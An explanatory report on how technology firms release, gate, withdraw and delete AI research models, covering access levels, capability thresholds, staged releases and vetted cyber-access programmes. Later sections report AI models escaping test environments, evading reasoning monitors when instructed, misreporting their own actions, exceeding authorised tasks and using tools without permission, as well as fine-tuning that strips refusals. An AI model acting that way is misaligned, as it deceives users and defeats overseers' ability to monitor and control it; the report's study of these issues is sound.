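# Gated access or deletion: how technology firms release, restrict and withdraw AI research models

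## What a release consists of and what can be taken back

An AI model is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Training on a large collection of text, images or sound adjusts the model's weights, a long list of numbers, often billions of them, until the program performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help. A research model is one that a laboratory builds to test or demonstrate an idea, before or instead of selling it as a product. The laboratory usually describes the model in a scientific paper. Universities and the research arms of technology firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft make research models.

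Some research models are easy to misuse. A model that can speak in any voice may help a patient who has lost their speech, but someone may also use it to imitate a relative on the phone. The firm that built it can publish it, give access only to people it approves (gated access), keep it in the laboratory, or publish it and later try to take it back. Whether the firm can take it back depends largely on what it first released.

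### The parts of a release

A research release can consist of a paper, the code, the weights, the training data, an online demo and a programming interface, but many releases leave some of these out.

The paper explains the method and reports the results. Even with no files attached, it proves that a capability is possible and shows roughly how to get it. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) adds that a detailed account of the training can save an imitator much of the work. Readers gain most if they can follow the method but could not have found it alone. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) cites a test in which Edward Raff tried to rebuild the work in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5 per cent. That test dates from 2019, however, and rewriting an algorithm costs far less than retraining a large model.

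Training code teaches a model from data, while inference code runs the trained model. A user who has both, along with the data, can in principle repeat the whole experiment. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports that this user often has to resolve clashes between software versions, work out which settings the authors intended, and repair the program that loads the data.

The weights are the part that matters most for misuse. A user who downloads them can run the model without limits, study its internals, pass it on, or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples to change what it does). Weights need inference code to run, but withholding that code gives little protection. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users could still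 run the full chatbot if they found substitute code online.

Access to the training data lets outsiders check it for bias or private material and helps them rebuild the model, but developers often withhold it. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by a large international panel, distinguishes open-weight models from "open source" ones because most open-weight releases lack the training code and data.

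A firm that offers a model through a demo or a programming interface (API) does not release any files. A demo is a web page where a visitor enters a sentence or a recording and gets a result. An API lets the user's own software send requests to the model, so others can build applications on it. Some APIs also let users fine-tune the model remotely.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers combine these parts in many ways, which "open" and "closed" describe poorly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges systems announced between 2018 and 2022 along six steps.

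| Step | What an outsider can do | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement or see selected outputs, at most | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Use what the developer has released so far, while more follows | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's page or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from other software, sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
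| Downloadable | Run and modify the model, without some parts such as the training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Inspect, run and rebuild everything | BLOOM (BigScience) |

More open releases let outsiders audit the system and do more research on it, but they make risks harder for the developer to control. A developer can separately choose to gate access to a hosted model, an API or a download, but not to a fully open release.

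One of these steps, staging, is a timetable rather than a level of access, and the seven-level scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it out. That scale instead separates APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that do not, and open releases with use restrictions from those without. Brammer's scale also has seven levels, including one for releasing only a paper and separate ones for gated and ungated downloads. All three scales mark the point where users get their own copy of the model instead of sending requests to someone else's computer.

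Solaiman later argued that the gradient omits whether people have the means to use the components a release makes available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this accessibility and divides it into resourcing (whether people can afford to run a component), technical usability (whether they can operate it) and utility (whether it does what they need, for instance in their language). Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, but running it takes at least eight specialised processors even in a reduced-precision form. The processors cost about $200,000, not including servers. Far more people may be able to use a closed model with a simple chat page.

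A firm that regrets a release can make the weights harder to get by removing them from the main download sites, although existing copies still work. The cost of running a model is less of a barrier when the model is small. Solaiman and colleagues note that one compact version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after launch: monitor use, limit the number of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse), cut off a user, or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove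 the safeguards, compress the model to run on cheaper machines and redistribute it, and the developer may never find out.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

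Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A firm in doubt therefore has a reason to offer hosted access first, although this delays researchers who need the weights.

Shevlane built a general approach on the same difference and named it structured access. The developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with an AI system. These controls must prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Use controls prevent harmful use by governing who may use the system, for what and how. A developer can build them into the model itself or into the procedure around it, for example by vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls work mainly by keeping the weights and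 training code out of users' hands.

A file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can operate. A developer can let people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the information. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information works badly, because users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it, including harm. His example is DialoGPT, which was released with code missing. By Shevlane's definition, the release of GPT-2 in successively larger versions was selective disclosure, not structured access, because OpenAI could not control how people modified the versions already released. Brammer nevertheless calls the GPT-2 release structured access, applying the term to any gradual opening of a model's components.

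The distinction between hosted and downloaded models is a little less clear in practice. Solaiman records that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Users of a hosted model can also train an imitation on its outputs, although a cap on requests makes this harder. A developer can keep some control over a downloaded copy by tying it to a licence key that expires, or by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane expects such locks to be less secure than hosting.

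### Four ways of taking a model back

People use "pulled", "withdrawn" and "deleted" loosely, and the words can refer to quite different acts. Suppose a firm's research group builds Wren, an invented speech model similar to Microsoft's VibeVoice, that can imitate a voice from a ten-second recording. The group publishes a paper, puts the code on the software-sharing site GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, and runs a demo on the firm's own servers. Two months later the firm learns that fraudsters are using Wren.

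*Suspension* means switching off a hosted model in a way that can be reversed. The firm takes the demo offline but leaves everything behind it in place, so it can switch the demo on again the next morning, perhaps with a new filter. Suspension doesn't affect copies of Wren that people have already downloaded.

*Withdrawal* ends public availability. The firm closes the demo for good and makes the GitHub and Hugging Face pages private. It still has the files, so it can go on studying Wren or share it with a few approved researchers.

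*Deletion of the published copy* means that the firm erases code or weights from the places where it published them. To a visitor, this looks much like a page that has gone private. The firm can withdraw part of the release by deleting the weights and leaving the code and paper up. It can also upload the deleted files again from its own copy.

*Full deletion* also covers the firm's own copies, on research servers, in backups and on staff laptops. Unless the firm then downloads somebody else's copy, it can no longer examine Wren, for example to test whether a suspicious recording came from it. The firm can retrain Wren if it kept the training code and data, but a second training run will not normally give identical weights.

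Somebody else may well have a copy, which none of the four acts would affect, but the acts still have some value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual misusers, while motivated ones can use copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. For Wren, the effect would depend largely on how many people had downloaded it in those two months.

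The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "recall" as any measure that aims to return to the provider, take out of service or disable the use of an AI system that deployers have already received. It defines "withdrawal" as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Because both definitions refer to a measure's aim, a provider could, on a literal reading, recall a system while copies of it kept running.

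### Why research models are a special case

Keeping a model's weights private breaks with custom in scientific research, though not when the model is a commercial product. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes a field in which sharing is routine and expected. Researchers see their code much as a biologist sees a laboratory notebook. No written account can convey billions of weights, so the model is its own best description, and other scientists need it to verify that it performs as claimed. When retraining would take weeks and thousands of dollars, colleagues generally expect the authors to publish the weights. Corporate laboratories face the same expectation because they publish in the same places. Google's AI research group had 178 papers at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading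 conference.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to 69 per cent in 2024. They also cite an earlier attempt to repeat published experiments, which succeeded for six of seven papers that shared code and data (86 per cent) and five of fifteen that shared only data (33 per cent). The gap suggests that sharing code makes experiments easier to repeat, but the samples are too small for the exact rates to be reliable.

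The trend may have reversed more recently. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied a partly different set of conferences and found that code sharing fell at all of them in 2025. They put the level at 40 to 50 per cent of papers, but that figure also counts theoretical papers, so it is not directly comparable with the 69 per cent.

Companies have reasons to withhold parts of a release, including legal risk, security and competition. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that the field usually accepts a compromise in which the company publishes the weights and inference code, possibly under a binding licence, and keeps the training code private. Others can then confirm the reported scores but have little way of finding out what data and training method produced them. This compromise is awkward if the concern is misuse, because the weights and inference code are the working tool.

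Research models also often have nobody assigned to monitor their use. Shevlane found that AI researchers ordinarily know little about how people use their work and often see this as outside their responsibility. For GPT-3, its first product, OpenAI wrote rules of use and set up monitoring to enforce them. A research group that uploads its files and moves on to the next paper has no such arrangement, and it could not enforce rules once the weights are public. Hosting the model would restore that control, but the infrastructure may be too burdensome for many academic laboratories. Shevlane therefore suggested a shared hub that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who may use what. A large firm can afford the servers. Its difficulty is more likely to be staffing, because a research group is not set up to run a service and someone would have to answer applications,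 read abuse reports and decide when to switch the model off.

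## Deciding before release who may have a model

Large firms usually review a new model before launch to decide who may have it. The project team explains what the model does, specialists test it, and someone senior approves a release, sometimes to fewer people than the team had hoped. Microsoft has published a fairly full account of its reviews.

### Microsoft's review

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure used between July 2025 and June 2026. A team that wants to launch a generative AI product first answers a few factual questions about it. The answers determine the project's risk level, and an automatic system sends the team the requirements for that level. Microsoft designed this step for employees who are not experts in AI risk. The report's chapter on release does not list the questions, so an outsider cannot tell from it which answers lead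 to stricter requirements. Employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases during the year.

Some projects also need a Sensitive Use review, in which the company's Office of Responsible AI advises the team. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities in a consequential way, as a system that ranks patients for healthcare might;
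- cause significant physical or psychological injury, which is a risk with safety alarms in factories;
- restrict or undermine human rights, for example when cameras in public spaces discourage people from assembling.

The office received more than 450 of these cases in the year, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30 per cent involved agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as operating a computer. The chapter gives no figure for projects that reviewers stopped or sent back, so the totals don't show how strict the process is.

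Applying the three triggers to Wren, the invented voice-imitation model from the previous section, requires judgement. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping could cause serious psychological injury, so Wren would probably qualify. Ordinary financial fraud fits the triggers less clearly. In either case, someone on the team has to anticipate the misuse.

The report describes the testing of MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft model that generates images from text. Testers first ran the model without filters and found that adversarial prompts could get a limited set of harmful images out of it. They then turned on filters that screen both the prompt and the finished image, tested the filtered model on internal collections of adversarial prompts, and added detectors for the cases that got through. After testing on a public benchmark, they looked separately at child safety, where they made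 the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless images.

This works only for a hosted model. Microsoft had also removed violent and abusive images from the training data, and that protection is part of the model. But a person who downloaded the weights would have received roughly what the testers had before anyone switched on a filter. A team that plans to publish weights therefore can't rely on a test of the filtered product.

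Microsoft often gives a small group access to a product before opening it to the public. These early users can expose problems that testers missed. MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, went first to selected customers in a private preview, then through broader testing, and reached public preview in August 2026. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, spent about three months in an early-access programme before its general release in June.

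The release chapter covers models, platform services and applications. Its examples include one open-weight model, Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer. The chapter has no separate rule for the code, weights or demo that a research group publishes alongside a paper. Such a release may have no customers or preview stage, and the group may see it as part of publishing the science rather than as a launch. A team can also forget a required check, as happened with the toxicity test for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 in 2024.

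### Capability thresholds

Microsoft's triggers concern the effects of a use. For the most powerful models, developers also set limits based on what the model can do. They name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company must take extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that companies also commit to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready, and to testing models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities.

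The companies wrote these rules themselves and revise them often, so the table gives the date of the version it describes.

| Company and version | Threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Evaluators rate the risk from a tracked ability as high or critical | Review the model further and add safeguards before deployment; pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
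| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented new ones | High: have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: have them during development as well |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Several, including significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Protect the weights and block weapons-related misuse; publish regular risk reports |
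| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without added protection | Secure the weights; show in a written safety case that the risk is acceptable before general release |
| Meta, February 2025 | High: the model significantly helps towards a catastrophic outcome. Critical: it uniquely enables one | High: do not release it until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development |

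Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a collection of company disclosures, Microsoft names three: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and autonomous expert-level work, including AI research. The 2026 update explains how the company also tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft says the update is a clarification and did not change its operational policy.

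Meta's 2025 rules were the most explicit about withholding a model. If a model reached the High level, only a core research team could keep using it. This suited Meta because it published the weights of its main models at the time, so safeguards around a hosted service would not have helped.

A company can change the thresholds it sets in its own policy. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a narrower promise to delay development if it judges both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

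Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two levels in the table come from the April 2025 revision, which the company explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

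In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a language model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

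Without waiting for proof, OpenAI moved Astra into more isolated test environments, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new security requirements. Another reason for caution was that a different OpenAI model had recently broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's computers. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

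The new monitoring system checked the model's internal activity and its actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or sabotage. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

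On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the reasons for the release. The model resisted jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

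OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged Astra safer overall because it broke security rules less often than Sol, but one of the safeguards that justified the release had become less dependable.

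OpenAI released Astra to the public less than four weeks after the first warning, even though the model had crossed the highest threshold. In response to the crossing, the company added protections and slowed some of its work. It could rely on monitoring because Astra is a hosted model.

### Testing open weights for the worst case

A year earlier, OpenAI faced the harder version of the problem with gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. Users could train the refusals out of the model, so testing only the original would have missed much of the danger. OpenAI therefore tried to build the version that a capable misuser would want.

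Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test's method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The imagined attacker had strong technical skills, plenty of computing power and a good collection of specialist training material, but not the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals would match that description, so the test is demanding.

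The team began with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web while it learned to solve them. For cybersecurity, they gave it a programming environment and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

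OpenAI compared the results with two groups of models. It used one group, its own closed models, to judge whether the altered gpt-oss had reached a dangerous level in absolute terms. The altered model scored below o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had rated below the High threshold in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training.

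Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, to assess marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. In biology, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on some tests, but on most tests another open model scored about as well. They concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology without substantially advancing it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

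Testing the altered model gives better evidence than testing the unaltered one, because the altered model is what a misuser would have. This evidence becomes less reliable over time. The weights stay in circulation while training methods improve, so a later attacker may get more out of them than OpenAI's staff could in 2025. Attackers can also connect an old model to new software tools. The test covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it gives no estimate for fraud, harassment or impersonation. Developers of a model like Wren could use the same method by training it to imitate a voice from less audio, or to drop any audible label, and then measuring how many listeners it fools.

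### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had no thresholds or test of this kind in 2019, when it developed GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it. Its researchers worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. On 14 February the company published its paper on GPT-2 with only the smallest version of the model. It released the larger versions over the next nine months.

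| Date in 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI spaced out its releases of GPT-2 to give researchers time to study each version before the next one came out. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI watched public online forums for signs of misuse and spoke to outside experts about what better-organised groups were doing. The company found people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, but no strong evidence that anybody was doing so.

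Four outside research groups studied GPT-2 in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories that the model had written and asked how credible they were. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the next largest, which suggested that releasing it would add little to the danger of fake news. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but considered it too unreliable to use without other evidence.

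It is hard to know how much the delay achieved. The absence of visible misuse could mean that staging worked, that GPT-2 was less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared, or that propagandists did not discuss their work in public. Outsiders also limited how long OpenAI could wait. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the largest size, which they had trained by following the method in OpenAI's paper and using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. If the researchers had found serious misuse of the May version, OpenAI could have cancelled the later releases but not recalled that one.

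### Two decisions in September 2026

Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided against releasing its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported on 29 September that the model had failed OpenAI's internal tests of safety and alignment (how well a model does what its users and developers intend).

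Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went beyond the authorised task without checking with them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without asking for permission. These faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. An agent asked to tidy up a folder may delete files elsewhere, and the user may not find out if the agent's report leaves that out.

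Jain described a trade-off behind the decision. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to work on tasks by themselves without taking shortcuts. A model that stops to ask permission at every step is of little use as an agent, but it is difficult to train one that persists with hard work and still stays within its authority.

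GPT-6.1 was reportedly less honest about its actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which users already had. Holding it back meant that users missed an upgrade but kept their existing service, so the decision was probably easier than withholding a wholly new kind of system would have been.

The case also shows that capability thresholds, which test only whether a model can do dangerous things, can miss a reason to withhold it. OpenAI released a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity but shelved the next one because of its conduct, which is not among the three categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering conduct, because it lists loss of control as a risk and defines it partly as being unable to direct a model reliably.

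OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. Engadget reports that the company planned to look for the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that retraining alone would be enough. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Barez warned that a model may learn to do better on the tests that exposed a problem while the problem remains, and wanted evidence that any improvement carries over to new situations.

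Barez welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders could therefore see that the company had applied a standard but had little means of judging whether it was the right one.

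Pressure for outside control was growing at the same time. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI had also suspended training of its most powerful models after one of them exploited a flaw in its network settings during a test and got answers from an outside chatbot. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that the model in that test was different from GPT-6.1 Astra, so the halt in training and the cancelled release were separate decisions.

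That week, on 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and give it only to selected users (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI, Google let some people outside the company use its model and left open the possibility of a wider release.

Whether gated access or deletion is better depends on the fault. Choosing users carefully can reduce the risk that criminals will misuse a model, but it does not protect honest users from a model that misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Selected users may still be able to help if they know about the problem and keep the model away from anything valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic had made a choice like Google's when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to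 organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

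## How gated access for verified researchers works and where it fails

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to it through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to repair it first. The flaws would have stayed open if Anthropic had given nobody access, while a public release would have helped attackers as soon as it helped defenders.

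OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), which lets approved security specialists use its models with fewer refusals. On Hugging Face, anyone who publishes a model can require users to request access before they download it.

Gated access can also cover the results of an experiment. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues described using AI design tools to rewrite toxins and other dangerous proteins, to test whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would still detect them. Often it did not, and the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the work, but the same files could help somebody get a dangerous order past the screening. The researchers therefore gave the sensitive material to the International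 Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that now decides who may have it.

| Gate | What lies behind it | Who approves users |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview, a hosted model | Anthropic |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Hosted models with fewer refusals | OpenAI |
| Gated download on Hugging Face | A file of weights | Whoever published the model |
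| IBBIS arrangement | Data and code, sorted by hazard | IBBIS, with a committee of biosecurity experts |

### Who may apply

Anthropic picked Glasswing's members itself. The named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access with them. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A university group that wants to study how the model finds flaws, but maintains no widely used software, would hardly meet that standard.

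Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which let vetted security specialists use its other models with fewer restrictions. On 6 October it merged the two. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the combined program, which has three tiers. Permitted work includes red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

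| Tier | Permitted work | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised attacks and the tools for them | Security testing firms, in-house and government red teams |
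| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A limited group of organisations, reviewed together with the US government |

OpenAI has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks and vulnerability research. As at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier. They also need a paid plan, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* reported in May 2026 that the programme had hundreds of organisations and thousands of individual members. The organisations were mainly security companies, large technology firms and banks.

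On Hugging Face, anyone with an account can ask for a gated model. The publisher decides whether that is enough.

### Checking identity, institution and purpose

An applicant to Anthropic's programme gives details about themselves and their organisation, describes their security work, and states that they have the required security controls. An outside firm, Persona, checks the applicant's identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the applicant holds a passport, driving licence or national identity card up to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal. The check usually takes less than five minutes.

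Persona does not accept student cards or employee badges, so this check establishes who somebody is but not where they work. Anthropic has a separate process for organisations, in which an administrator applies once for everybody and assigns places to staff. If the organisation uses Claude through a cloud company such as Google, the administrator must also run a command in the organisation's cloud account to show that they control it.

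According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI asks individuals for a government identity document and carries out know-your-customer checks, like those banks make on new clients. Individual members must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret code nobody can copy, and a passkey stored on a phone does not count. The key requirement is meant to stop criminals who cannot pass verification from taking over the accounts of people who have.

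Purpose is the hardest of the three to check, because the applicant is describing what they intend to do. A fraudster can invent a research project, and an honest applicant can change their mind. Anthropic therefore looks at circumstances that are easier to establish. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for which it may turn an organisation down:

- its main business is not defensive security;
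- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does;
- the law where it operates, or other local conditions, could let somebody divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to share access;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, who might use the results for something else.

An honest researcher can be excluded for the third reason just because of the country they live in. Microsoft likewise decides who can use its face recognition technology partly by what they plan to do with it.

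IBBIS asks for an applicant's identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts then review the request. The experts can assess whether a proposed experiment makes sense, which an identity check cannot show. This method suits a specialised dataset with few likely users, but it would be slow and expensive for a programme with thousands of members.

Gated access on Hugging Face can be almost a formality. By default, the site automatically approves requests from users who agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. Publishers can instead review requests by hand and add questions about affiliation or purpose, but they need staff to check the answers.

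The published waiting times are targets. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that a review for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, but a qualifying organisation gets Defense Access in the meantime. Users who reach Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. These delays are short for a research project but long for a hospital under cyberattack.

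### What the applicant signs

The contract for OpenAI's programme appears in English on *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of an earlier application form. The customer guarantees its answers are true and promises to report any material change. Only its own staff may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. The customer may not share or sell its login details, or the abilities they unlock, without OpenAI's written consent. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects somebody else has used them.

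If the customer breaks these terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must also cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the liability limits in OpenAI's ordinary contract do not apply. Government bodies that cannot lawfully accept this clause are exempt. A bank may be able to accept it easily, but a university's legal review may take longer than OpenAI's review of the application.

Anthropic allows approved organisations to use the programme on their own code, products and infrastructure. A security company that wants to use it on a client's systems must apply again for each service, accept six security commitments and name a company officer who takes responsibility. The client may receive a finished report or repaired code but may not query the model. Without this rule, an approved firm could resell access to people Anthropic had not checked.

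IBBIS requires approved users to sign agreements tailored to the material they receive, including promises of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows files to be made public once the risk has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Such a plan is needed because scientific data may still matter in twenty years. Commercial programmes seldom need one, because the developer expects to replace the model within months.

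### What an approved user receives

Approval for a cyber programme usually brings a hosted model with some of its safeguards relaxed. The difference can be large. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten exercises in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyberattack in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security gives the results:

- for an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt;
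- with Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded;
- with Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

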